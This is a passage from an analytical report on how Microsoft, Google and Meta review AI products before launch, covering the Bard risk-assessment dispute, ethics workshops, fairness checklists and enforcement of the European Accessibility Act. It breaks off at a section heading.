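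Only Microsoft's riskiest products get independent testing. According to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a central team separate from the product teams tries to make these products misbehave, while product teams generally test the rest themselves. Under its framework for highly capable models, Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Like OpenAI's thresholds, that framework covers dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a product that excludes disabled people would not trigger the pause.

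### The ethics team that Microsoft closed

In its best-known cut to ethics staff, Microsoft laid off people who helped product teams apply its rules. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society team peaked in 2020 at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. One former member said that colleagues would read the company's principles and not know how to apply them, so the team showed them how. The team also designed a role-playing game to help designers imagine how a product might cause harm.

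In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said that the work was moving into product teams and that the central team would continue. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

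Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for AI ethics across its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. That may well be true, and launch review continued after the closure. But the closure removed people whose main job was to turn principles into designs, when product teams had the least time to do this themselves. Montgomery's remarks are unusually direct evidence that speed was a reason for a reorganisation, because Platformer obtained a recording of them.

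The team had already had trouble getting its advice adopted. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, it warned that users could imitate an artist by typing the artist's name, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be correct if Microsoft made changes other than blocking names.

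Scott now co-leads the council that oversees Microsoft's responsible AI work, which meets quarterly. The programme now has a leader who can move a release date, but he is also one of the executives who Montgomery said wanted to move quickly.

### The risk assessment before Bard

Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and set up a Responsible Innovation team to review projects against them. More senior decisions went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives. In 2020, Google judged a chatbot called Meena too risky to release, according to three people The New York Times interviewed for an April 2023 article, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

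ChatGPT's success in late 2022 changed Google's priorities. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) recounts that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and that his top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the council to drop its usual caution. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation team, attended a meeting with the council and, in a recording, described Walker's message to the executives as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

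Employees who tested Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, found serious faults. One reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reports that another wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in a February 2023 message that almost 7,000 people saw.

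In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk assessment that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

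Nobody has published the two versions, so the public evidence doesn't show who was right about the severity of the risks. The accounts of the recommendation are compatible. Gennai could have removed it because she thought it was outside the reviewers' job. She and a group of senior leaders together approved a limited launch with further training, safeguards and disclaimers.

Google argued that it had limited the release because of these debates, so the review had some effect. A small trial is a sensible way to find faults in a chatbot. But if calling a product an experiment stops reviewers from recommending against it, managers under pressure to launch have a good reason to use that label. Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries in May, less than two months after the limited release.

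A company could avoid this kind of dispute by keeping the reviewers' original text and requiring a manager who disagrees to add a signed reply. The executives could still approve the launch, but they would know what the reviewers had recommended.

### Google's reviewers since Bard

Google's Responsible Innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, BTW Media reports. Gennai, who led the team, left in January 2024, and Google moved about 90 per cent of its roughly 30 members to trust and safety, which combats abuse of Google's services. About three people remained. A spokesperson said the change would strengthen and extend the work but did not explain who would now review projects against the principles.

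Google revised the principles themselves in February 2025, dropping its earlier commitments to avoid work on weapons and surveillance, as *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* describes. Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. The revision made a reviewer's job harder, because someone who objects to a surveillance product can no longer point to a published promise and has to argue that the product's harms outweigh its benefits. The earlier list had never prohibited the sort of faults that worried Bard's reviewers, or products that disabled people could not use.

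By early 2026 Google had a more formal process, at least on paper. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central reviews by risk experts and several other forums. Google also publishes model cards, which summarise how it built each model and what the model is for. It published its reasons for judging the Gemini 3 model safe to release.

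Google then reorganised its reviewers again. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that this would reduce the team's independence and its ability to find risks in new models. The Responsible Innovation team had also belonged to global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, and was there during the dispute over Bard.

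Separating reviewers from the engineers could help, because the people building a model would no longer manage the reviewers. But the reviewers might lose early access to the model, and a department that defends the company in public has reasons to prefer a mild report.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, Meta could not release a new feature until human reviewers had considered privacy, harm to children, misinformation and other risks. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments.

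Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review projects that involve new risks or whose teams ask for more feedback.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and keeping people for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. According to IAPP, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and denied that AI was making risk decisions. The accounts conflict less if the software mostly applies rules that people wrote in advance, but the product team's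 answers would still determine which rules it applied.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not reward them for prioritising privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could remove duplicated work and was necessary for speed and quality, as long as people checked the results.

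There is a good case for some automation. If reviewers have 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 product changes, each change gets two hours. If software handles 900 routine changes, the other 100 can get 20 hours each. But this benefit depends on keeping the reviewers, and in October 2025 the press reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had reduced the need for them.

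Auditing a random sample is a weak safeguard when serious mistakes are rare. If three of the 900 automated approvals were dangerous and the company checked a random 5 per cent, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding any of the three. Auditors would do better to concentrate on, for example, products for children or features that can lock people out of an account.

What the review form asks also matters. A team that has never thought about blind customers will answer "no" if asked whether the selfie check could exclude disabled people. Asking whether a customer can finish signing up without using the camera would produce a more useful answer.

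It is unclear how much of Meta's process was automated in 2026, or how many mistakes the audits had found. Outside obligations limit how much the company can automate. Current and former employees said that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, requires privacy reviews. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

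### Who reviews and who can refuse

| | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Product teams, local "champions" and a central office | A DeepMind forum for models, central experts and other forums for applications | Mostly software, with people for new or complex risks |
| When | Before development and before each stage of release, under the 2022 rules | Before launch | Before launch |
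| Who can stop a launch | Reviewers whose approval the rules require | For models, the DeepMind forum | Human reviewers in some cases, otherwise the product team confirms compliance |
| What the company publishes | Number of reviews, selected cases and product documents | A yearly report, model cards and some safety reports | Quarterly reports on harmful content |

It is less clear at any of the three who can overrule a refusal.

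Reviewers inside a product team usually hear about a feature earlier and understand it better, but they may report to someone whose bonus depends on launching it. Central reviewers are more independent but can be too few or too remote to notice a problem. Microsoft combines both kinds of reviewer in what it calls a hub-and-spoke model. This seems the most sensible arrangement, provided that local reviewers can take an objection to the central office without the product manager's permission and that the central office sets their pay.

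A veto would have helped Bard's two reviewers only if they, or someone willing to listen to them, had held it. The executives on Google's council could presumably have blocked the launch, but they answered to a chief executive who wanted the product. Almost any internal veto is likewise more useful against an ordinary product manager than against a company-wide decision to hurry.

### Two outside boards

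Ethics board members from outside the company don't depend on it for their careers, so they should find it easier to object. In March 2019, Google set up a council of eight outsiders, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One academic withdrew, and Google cancelled the council in early April, before it had met.

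The argument over James was partly about whether the council should include a wide range of political opinion or exclude people whose views employees considered harmful to colleagues and users. Even if everyone had agreed on its members, the council would have reviewed very few products before launch, because Google planned only four meetings a year. It could have advised on general questions, such as whether to sell face recognition.

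Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had a more serious ethics board. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Within days Axon had paused the project, and nine of the board's 12 members had resigned.

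The board had more access than most outside critics ever get, enough to give specific advice before the announcement. But it could only advise, and the chief executive went ahead publicly when he thought the matter was urgent. Its members then drew attention by leaving, which they could do only once, and the company lost most of the people who had been willing to tell it that it was wrong.

An outside board would be more useful if the company had to consult it before announcing certain products and publish a reply to its advice, though it would still be too slow for ordinary features. Google has since created another council, on the long-term effects of highly capable AI, whose members are senior managers and directors of its parent company. These members have far more influence but much less independence than the outsiders on the 2019 council.

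### Whether review becomes a formality

Krieger's remark about box-checking applies to human reviews too. Teams soon learn which answers get them through a review, and a reviewer with ten cases a day may be inclined to accept a neatly completed form. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for substantive accountability rather than compliance with procedures, because companies can complete a procedure without improving a product.

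A review that rarely refuses a launch can still influence products, because teams may abandon bad ideas when they expect a refusal, or fix faults in order to pass. Companies could help outsiders tell whether a review is a formality by publishing how many products they changed, delayed or released despite an objection, and how many of the promised later fixes they made. They could do this without revealing unreleased products. However, the figures would expose them to criticism, and managers might respond by pressing reviewers not to object formally, so auditors would also need to see the original assessments.

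### Whether review slows useful products

Some employees have seen review as an obstacle to launching products. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta staff circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that worrying about problems the company could fix later was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment". He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that the difference was sometimes only weeks.

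He was right that delay hurts users as well as shareholders. But his argument assumes that review has to be slow, and it doesn't cover harms that a later fix cannot undo, such as an injury to someone who followed a chatbot's advice on scuba diving.

Much of the delay depends on staffing. In a simple model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a team that can finish ten reviews a day and receives eight will return a decision in half a day on average. If it receives 9.5 a day, the average rises to two days, and at 9.9, to ten days. A company that cuts a few reviewers from a busy team can create a long delay, which product managers will reasonably resent. Adding a few reviewers would shorten the wait without lowering the standard of review.

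Starting early also saves time, because reviewers can consider a proposal while engineers work on something else. Microsoft also limits the delay by releasing products in stages. It released Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage a calendar, to early-access users in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, went first to selected American adults, and its developers consulted Microsoft's disability and accessibility teams early in the project. Staged releases get a product to some users quickly, but they will reveal an accessibility fault only if some of those users are disabled.

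## Workshops and checklists used inside product teams

Launch reviewers usually see only part of a team's work, and often late. Product teams use workshops and checklists to look for ethical problems themselves while they are still making decisions. These tools seldom give anyone the power to delay a release, so their value depends on what the team can do about the problems it finds.

### Moral imagination workshops at Google

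Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people in product and research teams at Google. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* defines moral imagination as the ability to recognise that your own view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views. The facilitators wanted engineers to see the social effects of their products as part of their job.

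Teams volunteered for the workshops, which took one or two days, or 10 to 20 per cent of a two-week sprint. Beforehand, a facilitator asked about the project and prepared a "technomoral scenario", a story about the team's technology in future use. Participants first played people in the story, such as users, regulators or someone trying to abuse the product. They then discussed whose interests were at stake and what they were unsure about. Finally, they wrote "Responsibility Objectives", which committed them to particular investigations, design changes or reviews. Facilitators encouraged them to add these to documents they already used, such as their objectives and key results.

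In a workshop for a hypothetical payments team, an engineer might play a man who needs an account by Friday to receive his wages but has no passport. The team could then commit to testing a second sign-up route by the end of the quarter.

### How the workshops failed

The researchers used workshop materials, facilitators' notes, observations of 10 workshops, and interviews with facilitators and some participants. They analysed a varied selection of well-documented workshops in depth, then searched the rest for exceptions. They identified 24 ways a workshop can fail.

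Senior people sometimes dominated the workshops. In one, a manager presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. He also posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone, and the junior engineers said little. Before the next discussion, the facilitators collected written answers, and they invited junior staff by name to speak. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were challenging the manager's earlier points. In other workshops, quiet people gave only short, reluctant answers when called on.

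Some teams agreed too quickly, especially where disagreeing could harm someone socially or professionally. Colleagues who worked well together sometimes discussed issues less thoroughly for this reason. But follow-up interviews suggested that the teams whose members felt most comfortable speaking developed the most detailed ethical frameworks.

Participants also passed responsibility to others, saying things like "legal would need to weigh in". Facilitators treated this as a failure, but an engineer who says it may be accurately describing how the company works.

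Teams near a major launch tended to treat ethical questions that did not affect the current sprint as optional. The postponements mentioned earlier tended to happen when no colleague compared the consequences of an ethical failure with those of missing the deadline. These teams had volunteered, so teams with no interest in ethics would probably be even harder to reach under pressure.

### Trust and the missing measurements

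The researchers attribute a workshop's success or failure to "epistemic trust", the degree to which participants think the workshop, its facilitators and its content deserve serious attention. People trust a workshop only if it is relevant to their work and fits their goals, they feel free to speak, they believe they can act, and they find the facilitators competent. Trust should make people take part seriously, which should lead to better decisions.

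The idea that trust in a workshop leads a team to take follow-up action is plausible but partly circular, because follow-up action is also one of the suggested signs of trust. A team that would have acted anyway would appear to trust the workshop. A better test would measure trust at the end of the session and count product changes some months later.

The study draws nine design principles from the failures:

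- Tailor the scenario to the project.
- Present the workshop as a shared inquiry, not a correction.
- Use facilitators who understand both the technology and ethics.
- Give everyone a chance to speak.
- Leave responsibility with the participants.
- Challenge assumptions without attacking people.
- Agree on goals beforehand.
- Put the results into existing project documents.
- Explain why the session includes role-play.

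The advice is sensible, and much of it would improve any meeting. The researchers have not tested whether it prevents the failures. The only principle they link to deadline pressure is putting results into project documents, which they describe as a partial answer.

Nobody measured whether the workshops changed a product. Facilitators followed up with some teams, but the researchers have no systematic data on whether teams carried out their objectives. Objectives that teams added to planning documents received more attention in later discussions than conclusions nobody wrote down, but this may be because keener teams were more likely to write theirs down.

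One team shelved its objectives after a reorganisation changed the project, although its presentation and internal website on the ethical questions continued to interest colleagues. The facilitators also invited teams to consider whether to pursue a project at all, but no team delayed or dropped a product in the five episodes described in detail. The researchers had all worked at Google, and they acknowledge that the facilitators' judgements may be self-serving.

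### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

A checklist can stay with a project after the facilitators have left, but people may ignore it or fill it in carelessly. Airline pilots, for example, skipped items they thought other checks had covered. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) therefore designed a fairness checklist with the people who would use it.

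The researchers worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, most of them product managers, data scientists or engineers. They began with 14 interviews while drafting a checklist. In two rounds of workshops, 38 people marked which items would be easy or difficult and suggested changes. The researchers revised the draft after each round.

Participants described fairness work that depended on individuals willing to annoy their colleagues. One said there was no set point for raising objections, so the only way to do it was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors worked to a weekly schedule. Participants hoped a checklist would make it normal to raise a concern. There is some precedent in medicine, where nurses felt more able to speak up after hospitals introduced surgical checklists.

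They also feared that the checklist would become a box-ticking exercise. One recalled people who wrongly thought that completing a security checklist had made their product secure. Another warned that teams would find ways to meet any numerical target without making the product fairer. The final checklist therefore has no pass mark, and each team defines its own limits. This makes the checklist harder to complete without thinking, but a team in a hurry can choose a limit it already meets.

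Participants wanted the checklist to fit their existing work, so the researchers organised it by stage of development and suggested using it at meetings where teams already paused. They planned to try it out with teams, but did not test in this study whether it made any system fairer. In a later review of industry practice, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still worried that responsible AI documentation would become a box-ticking compliance exercise.

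### How teams adapt the checklist

For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 AI practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, then thought aloud while adapting the 2020 checklist to their own work. Because only three had used that checklist before, many answers were predictions about what a team would do.

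Participants expected to add rules from their own field, such as American health-privacy law, and to drop or regroup items. One team already discussed ethics at its half-day kick-off meeting. One participant preferred to add fairness questions to existing reviews because staff were tired of new ones. This saves time, but privacy reviewers may then treat unfairness as a minor part of privacy.

Adapting the checklist was also useful because it gave colleagues a shared vocabulary and a decision to refer back to. However, some items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant liked the question about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it.

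Most participants expected a product manager to adapt the checklist with help from data scientists. This is practical because product managers already handle compliance and know the schedule, but the person who decides which items apply may also be under the most pressure to launch. Participants were unsure who should approve a completed item or who could make the final "go" or "no-go" decision.

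### One checklist item in a two-week sprint

The published version, Madaio et al.'s *AI Fairness Checklist*, includes a step in which a team assesses its finished system against the fairness limits it set earlier. Suppose the payments team had set the same limit as in the Microsoft example, a maximum gap of two percentage points between the wrongful rejection rates for dark-skinned and light-skinned customers. The sprint might go as follows.

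| Working day | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product manager | Gives the item to a data scientist as a task |
| 2–4 | Data scientist | Runs the model on pairs of selfies and passport photographs |
| 5 | Data scientist and designer | Count wrongful rejections and look at individual failures |
| 6 | Whole team | Decides whether the system meets the limit |
| 7–9 | Engineers | Build whatever fix they can |
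| 10 | Product manager and senior manager | Decide whether to launch |

To compare the model's error rates by skin tone, the data scientist needs photographs, labelled for skin tone, of people who have consented to the test. If nobody collected these earlier, the sprint will end before the team has an answer. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 8 of 400 people with light skin and 24 of 400 with dark skin, or 2 and 6 per cent. With only 100 people in each group, the same rates would mean two and six rejections, a difference that could easily be chance.

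Even after the larger test, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one to seven points. The product manager could argue that it may be within the limit, and the data scientist that it is probably well above it. The team should decide how to treat an uncertain result before the test, when nobody knows which choice would delay the launch.

Suppose the team concludes that the answer is no. Retraining the model on a wider range of faces would take months. The team could make the match less strict in minutes, but that would let through more people using somebody else's passport. Staff could also check rejected applications by hand. If 5,000 genuine customers apply each week and a quarter of them have dark skin, the model will wrongly reject about 150. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 25 hours a week. The engineers could perhaps build this in three days, but dark-skinned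 customers would still have to wait for a manual check three times as often as light-skinned ones.

The checklist tells the team to revise a system that fails. If the team can't, it should document why, make contingency plans and "consider aborting development". A product manager can follow these instructions and still launch on time by considering this briefly and writing down the reasons. Retraining then goes into the backlog, where the team has to weigh it against the next feature.

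Through the exercise, the team would still have learned about the gap, found a partial fix, and left a record for anyone who later asked why the company launched. Another item is to test with a wide range of users even when a system meets its limits, which might reveal problems for a blind customer that a comparison by skin tone would miss. But the team could not delay the launch for the better fix.

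Over time, a checklist can gain the power to block a release. One participant told Madaio and colleagues in 2020 that teams at first would not block a release over accessibility problems but "now they definitely block shipping". The participant also said the accessibility checklist made the requirements clear, no matter how few people asked for a review. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a checklist works better when the company is prepared to hold back a product that fails it.

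### Failure to apply principles, or judgement made in the work?

Researchers disagree about what problem these exercises are meant to solve. Many think companies have adequate principles but fail to apply them. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, give five explanations for this gap, including divisions between disciplines and an excess of tools, and recommend a flexible impact assessment to close it. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* similarly argues that guidelines "currently fail to impact practice", partly because they are abstract and companies lack internal advocacy and accountability.

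Other researchers doubt that "gap" is the right description. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, point out that the problem persists despite the many toolkits and frameworks the field has produced to bridge the gap. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* asks why people don't start with the problem they are trying to solve and then decide which principles are relevant.

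In their November 2026 paper, Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires while making decisions that can look purely technical. One of their anti-trafficking interviewees had worked on a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. The team considered storing photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers decided the risk of harm was too great. A principle of respecting privacy would not have settled the question, because confusing two workers could also harm them.

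Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four stages at which an ethical concern can be lost. People may not notice it, may decide that something else matters more, may lack the means to act, or may build a response that is later narrowed or abandoned. A workshop could help people notice a concern and a checklist could make them explain a trade-off, but neither would give them the money or authority to act. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think a checklist alone may be too rigid and recommend that teams record their assumptions, trade-offs and rejected alternatives.

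Their criticism applies better to a list of yes-or-no questions than to the fairness checklist, which already asks for much of this. The payments team had to use judgement to choose a two-point limit, and again to interpret an uncertain result. But some failures are simpler, and nobody needed a new understanding of accessibility to add the captions that the large software company's own rules required for its voice product. Describing such an omission as a matter of judgement would make it too easy to excuse, and outsiders need some fixed requirements to hold a company to.

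If much of ethics is judgement made during the work, people need time to talk to users and change their minds. The interviewee with the worker-screening tool said that the "luxury of time" at a research institute made fieldwork and repeated revision possible. Another interviewee, who was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with its intended users, but their fellowship provided no resources, connections or mandate to do so, and a later deadline alone would not have changed that.

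## The European Accessibility Act as an outside deadline

Product managers can postpone a checklist item but not a legal deadline, so the European Accessibility Act is a useful test of whether a fixed deadline changes what companies release. The European Union adopted the act in April 2019 and required companies to comply from 28 June 2025. Companies therefore had more than six years to prepare, though individual teams may still have been rushed if their employers started late.

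### What the law covers

The Act is a directive, so each of the 27 member states had to write it into national law. The Council of the EU lists the main products and services it covers, including phones, computers, ticket machines, consumer banking, phone and internet services, e-books and online shopping. Wilson (2026) points out in *EAA*, a review by an accessibility consultancy, that a company based elsewhere must also comply if it has customers in the EU. The version of WCAG that applies is moving from 2.1 to 2.2, which adds nine criteria.

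The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019) extends the requirements to the methods banks use to identify their customers. The law would therefore probably protect the blind customer who faced the payments company's selfie check. The company would be responsible for making its service accessible even if another firm supplied the face-matching software, so it would at least be clear who had to answer for the fault. Software and hardware teams elsewhere passed that responsibility back and forth.

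The law would do less for the deaf users of the hypothetical video-calling app. Services that offer video must also carry real-time text, which appears on the other person's screen as somebody types it. This helps a deaf user whose colleagues are willing to type, but it does not turn speech into captions. The app's product manager could apparently comply while leaving captions in the backlog.

The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, welcomed the Act as a landmark. But EDF (2019) criticised the Act's limited scope, especially its weak coverage of transport and buildings.

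### Exemptions and transition periods

The Act exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover (or balance sheet) of no more than €2 million. A larger company can avoid a particular requirement if meeting it would change the basic nature of its product or impose a "disproportionate burden". To claim such a burden, it has to compare the cost of compliance with its overall costs and turnover, and with the likely benefit to disabled people. The company makes this assessment itself, keeps a record of it, and shows it to the authorities if they ask.

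A company that wants to avoid the work has an incentive to estimate a high cost and a low benefit. The EU's 2016 directive on public-sector websites has a similar exemption, but it rules out lack of priority, time or knowledge as a legitimate reason for claiming the exemption. Product teams usually give these reasons for leaving accessibility out.

The Act also includes transition periods. According to Eduverse's *European Accessibility Act (Directive (EU) 2019/882)*, companies can keep using some older products to provide services until 2030, and can keep existing self-service terminals for up to 20 years. Replacing thousands of cash machines at once would be expensive and wasteful, whereas an online shop can change its website within weeks. But a blind person whose local machine is new and inaccessible could wait up to 20 years for one they can use.

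### Who enforces it

Each country chooses its own regulators and penalties, but the penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. German law allows fines of up to €100,000, and Irish law allows prison sentences for serious offences.

Regulators have used these powers cautiously. *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis, 2026) describes a pattern in which regulators respond to complaints, order repairs and impose financial penalties only if the company misses the new deadline. Sweden's regulator opened its first cases in October 2025. It looked at the home page, a product page and the search function of large online shops and left apps for later. Dutch regulators began audits in spring 2026. *Accessibilité numérique* (Deboisière, 2026) reports that France's consumer protection authority is checking shopping sites and expects its first results in early 2027.

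*European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026) found no published fines under the Act in enforcement trackers as of late November 2026. Many accounts of the Act's enforcement come from companies that sell accessibility services or software. These companies have a reason to make the law sound frightening, so they are fairly credible when they report no fines.

Some pressure has come from customers instead. Davis reports that many software companies first felt the Act's effects when a customer's legal team asked them for proof of accessibility. A supplier that can't provide it may lose the sale, which a sales manager will notice sooner than a letter from a regulator. Companies that sell only to other businesses also get these requests, even though the Act mostly does not cover them directly.

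### Two French supermarkets

Associations of disabled people took four French retailers to court in November 2025 without waiting for the regulator to act. The first two rulings had opposite outcomes.

In May 2026, a court in Lille dismissed the case against Auchan's online business because the company was too small. The court applied the revenue threshold from an older French accessibility law, which covers only private companies with revenue of at least €250 million, as the law firm BCLP explains. Auchan's online business had revenue of €144 million in 2024, according to Silktide, which sells accessibility software. Accounts of the audit evidence differ, but the site had serious failures in more than two-thirds of the sections examined, and the court called its accessibility "fairly low".

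The associations appealed two days later, arguing that the court had misread both French and EU law. The EU's exemption for services stops at €2 million, so if the ruling stands, many medium-sized companies that the EU meant to include could escape the requirement in France.

On 4 June, a court in Caen ruled against Carrefour. The court gave the company six months to make its website and grocery app accessible, set a penalty of €500 for each day of delay after that, and awarded €10,000 in damages, according to AccessiWay, another accessibility company. Carrefour had argued that it already met 71 per cent of the criteria in France's accessibility standard, about double its score three years earlier, but the court gave more weight to whether people could use the site than to how much it had improved.

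If Carrefour's figures are right, the company had done a lot of work before any judge ordered it to. The Act's approaching deadline may have prompted this work, but so may the older French law, which already applied to a company of its size. The order then gave Carrefour six months to do the rest. That period ends in December 2026, nearly a year and a half after the Act began to apply.

The penalty of €500 a day, or €3,500 a week, would do little by itself to change the order of a backlog. If the figures in the earlier captions example had been in euros, it would have raised the captions' score from 2 to about 3.2, still far below the typical new feature's 10. The penalty would have to be nearly seven times as large to make the scores equal. It also begins only after a lawsuit and a six-month warning, so a cynical company could do nothing until somebody sued it. As in the earlier model of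 two competitors, a penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from skipping the work, and €500 a day is unlikely to exceed that gain for one of Europe's biggest retailers.

But executives don't treat a court order like an ordinary backlog item. Carrefour has also had months of bad publicity, and the court could impose a heavier penalty if the company ignored this one. American ethics staff found that a lawyer's word could end an argument among executives, so a judge's should be at least as persuasive.

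### One million home pages

Every February, WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, uses automated software to scan the home pages of the million most popular websites. The scan is the best-known measure of web accessibility. The WebAIM (2025) report came four months before the Act applied, and the 2026 report about eight months after. In *This, Still Not for Everyone*, Ott (2026) compares the recent results with those of 2019.

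| Year | Home pages with detectable WCAG failures | Errors per page | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | About 60 | 782 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 |

Companies had six years' notice of the Act, and in that time the share of home pages with detectable failures fell by three percentage points. Many of these sites have no European customers, so this is not a fair measure of how well companies prepared. But online shops, which the Act covers if they sell to Europeans, had 71 errors per page in 2025, 40 per cent more than the average site.

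Most of the faults were simple. Six types, including faint text, images without descriptions and unlabelled form fields, made up 96 per cent of all errors detected in 2025, and they had been the most common types for five years. An engineer can fix many of them in minutes, so it is hard to believe that companies left them on their home pages that long for lack of time.

A page that passes the scan may still be unusable. WebAIM (2020) estimated that software can detect only 25 to 35 per cent of possible failures. It cannot determine, for example, whether a blind customer could choose a delivery time and pay. The scan also covers only home pages, so it misses the checkout, where an accessibility fault is most likely to cost a shop a sale.

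Errors rose from 2025 to 2026, but a change in either direction would not show whether the Act worked. Errors per page fell from 60.9 to 51.4 between 2020 and 2021 and rose from 50.0 to 56.8 between 2023 and 2024, both before the Act applied. The list of popular sites changes each year, and WebAIM sometimes changes its tests. Pages also keep growing. Errors per page element fell slightly in 2026, from 4.1 to 3.9 per cent, because the number of elements grew faster than the number of errors. A blind user still meets about five more barriers on each page than in 2025.

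Ott suggests that the change in the share of failing pages may be normal variation. The scan covers a million pages, so the change is too large to be sampling error, but it could easily reflect changes in the list of sites or in how people build them.

A better test would compare shops that sell to Europeans with similar shops that don't. If errors rose from 70 to 72 per page in the first group and from 70 to 80 in the second, the Act might have prevented eight errors per page, even though the scan would show accessibility getting worse in both groups. But a company that sells in both Europe and America may use the same code for all its customers. The Act would then improve American pages too, and the comparison would understate its effect.

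### Deadlines that governments move

The EU kept to the date it had set for the Accessibility Act, but other legal deadlines have been less firm. Satish M reports that the US Department of Justice postponed the dates in its rule on state and local government websites to 2027 and 2028.

The EU's AI Act was due to impose its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit, in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Its main reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

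That reason has some merit, because a company can't easily show that its system is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. Web developers, by contrast, had used WCAG for two decades before the Accessibility Act applied. But the proposal also rewarded companies that had waited. A company that had spent 2025 testing a recruitment system for bias had paid for work that its competitors might be able to postpone for more than a year.

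The proposal could affect backlogs before lawmakers voted on it. A product manager who thinks there is an even chance of a delay has a reason to work on something else in the meantime, just as a manager who might get an exemption from a launch condition has a reason to put off meeting it. Governments that want companies to start early therefore need a reputation for keeping to their deadlines.

### Compliance as a motive for designers

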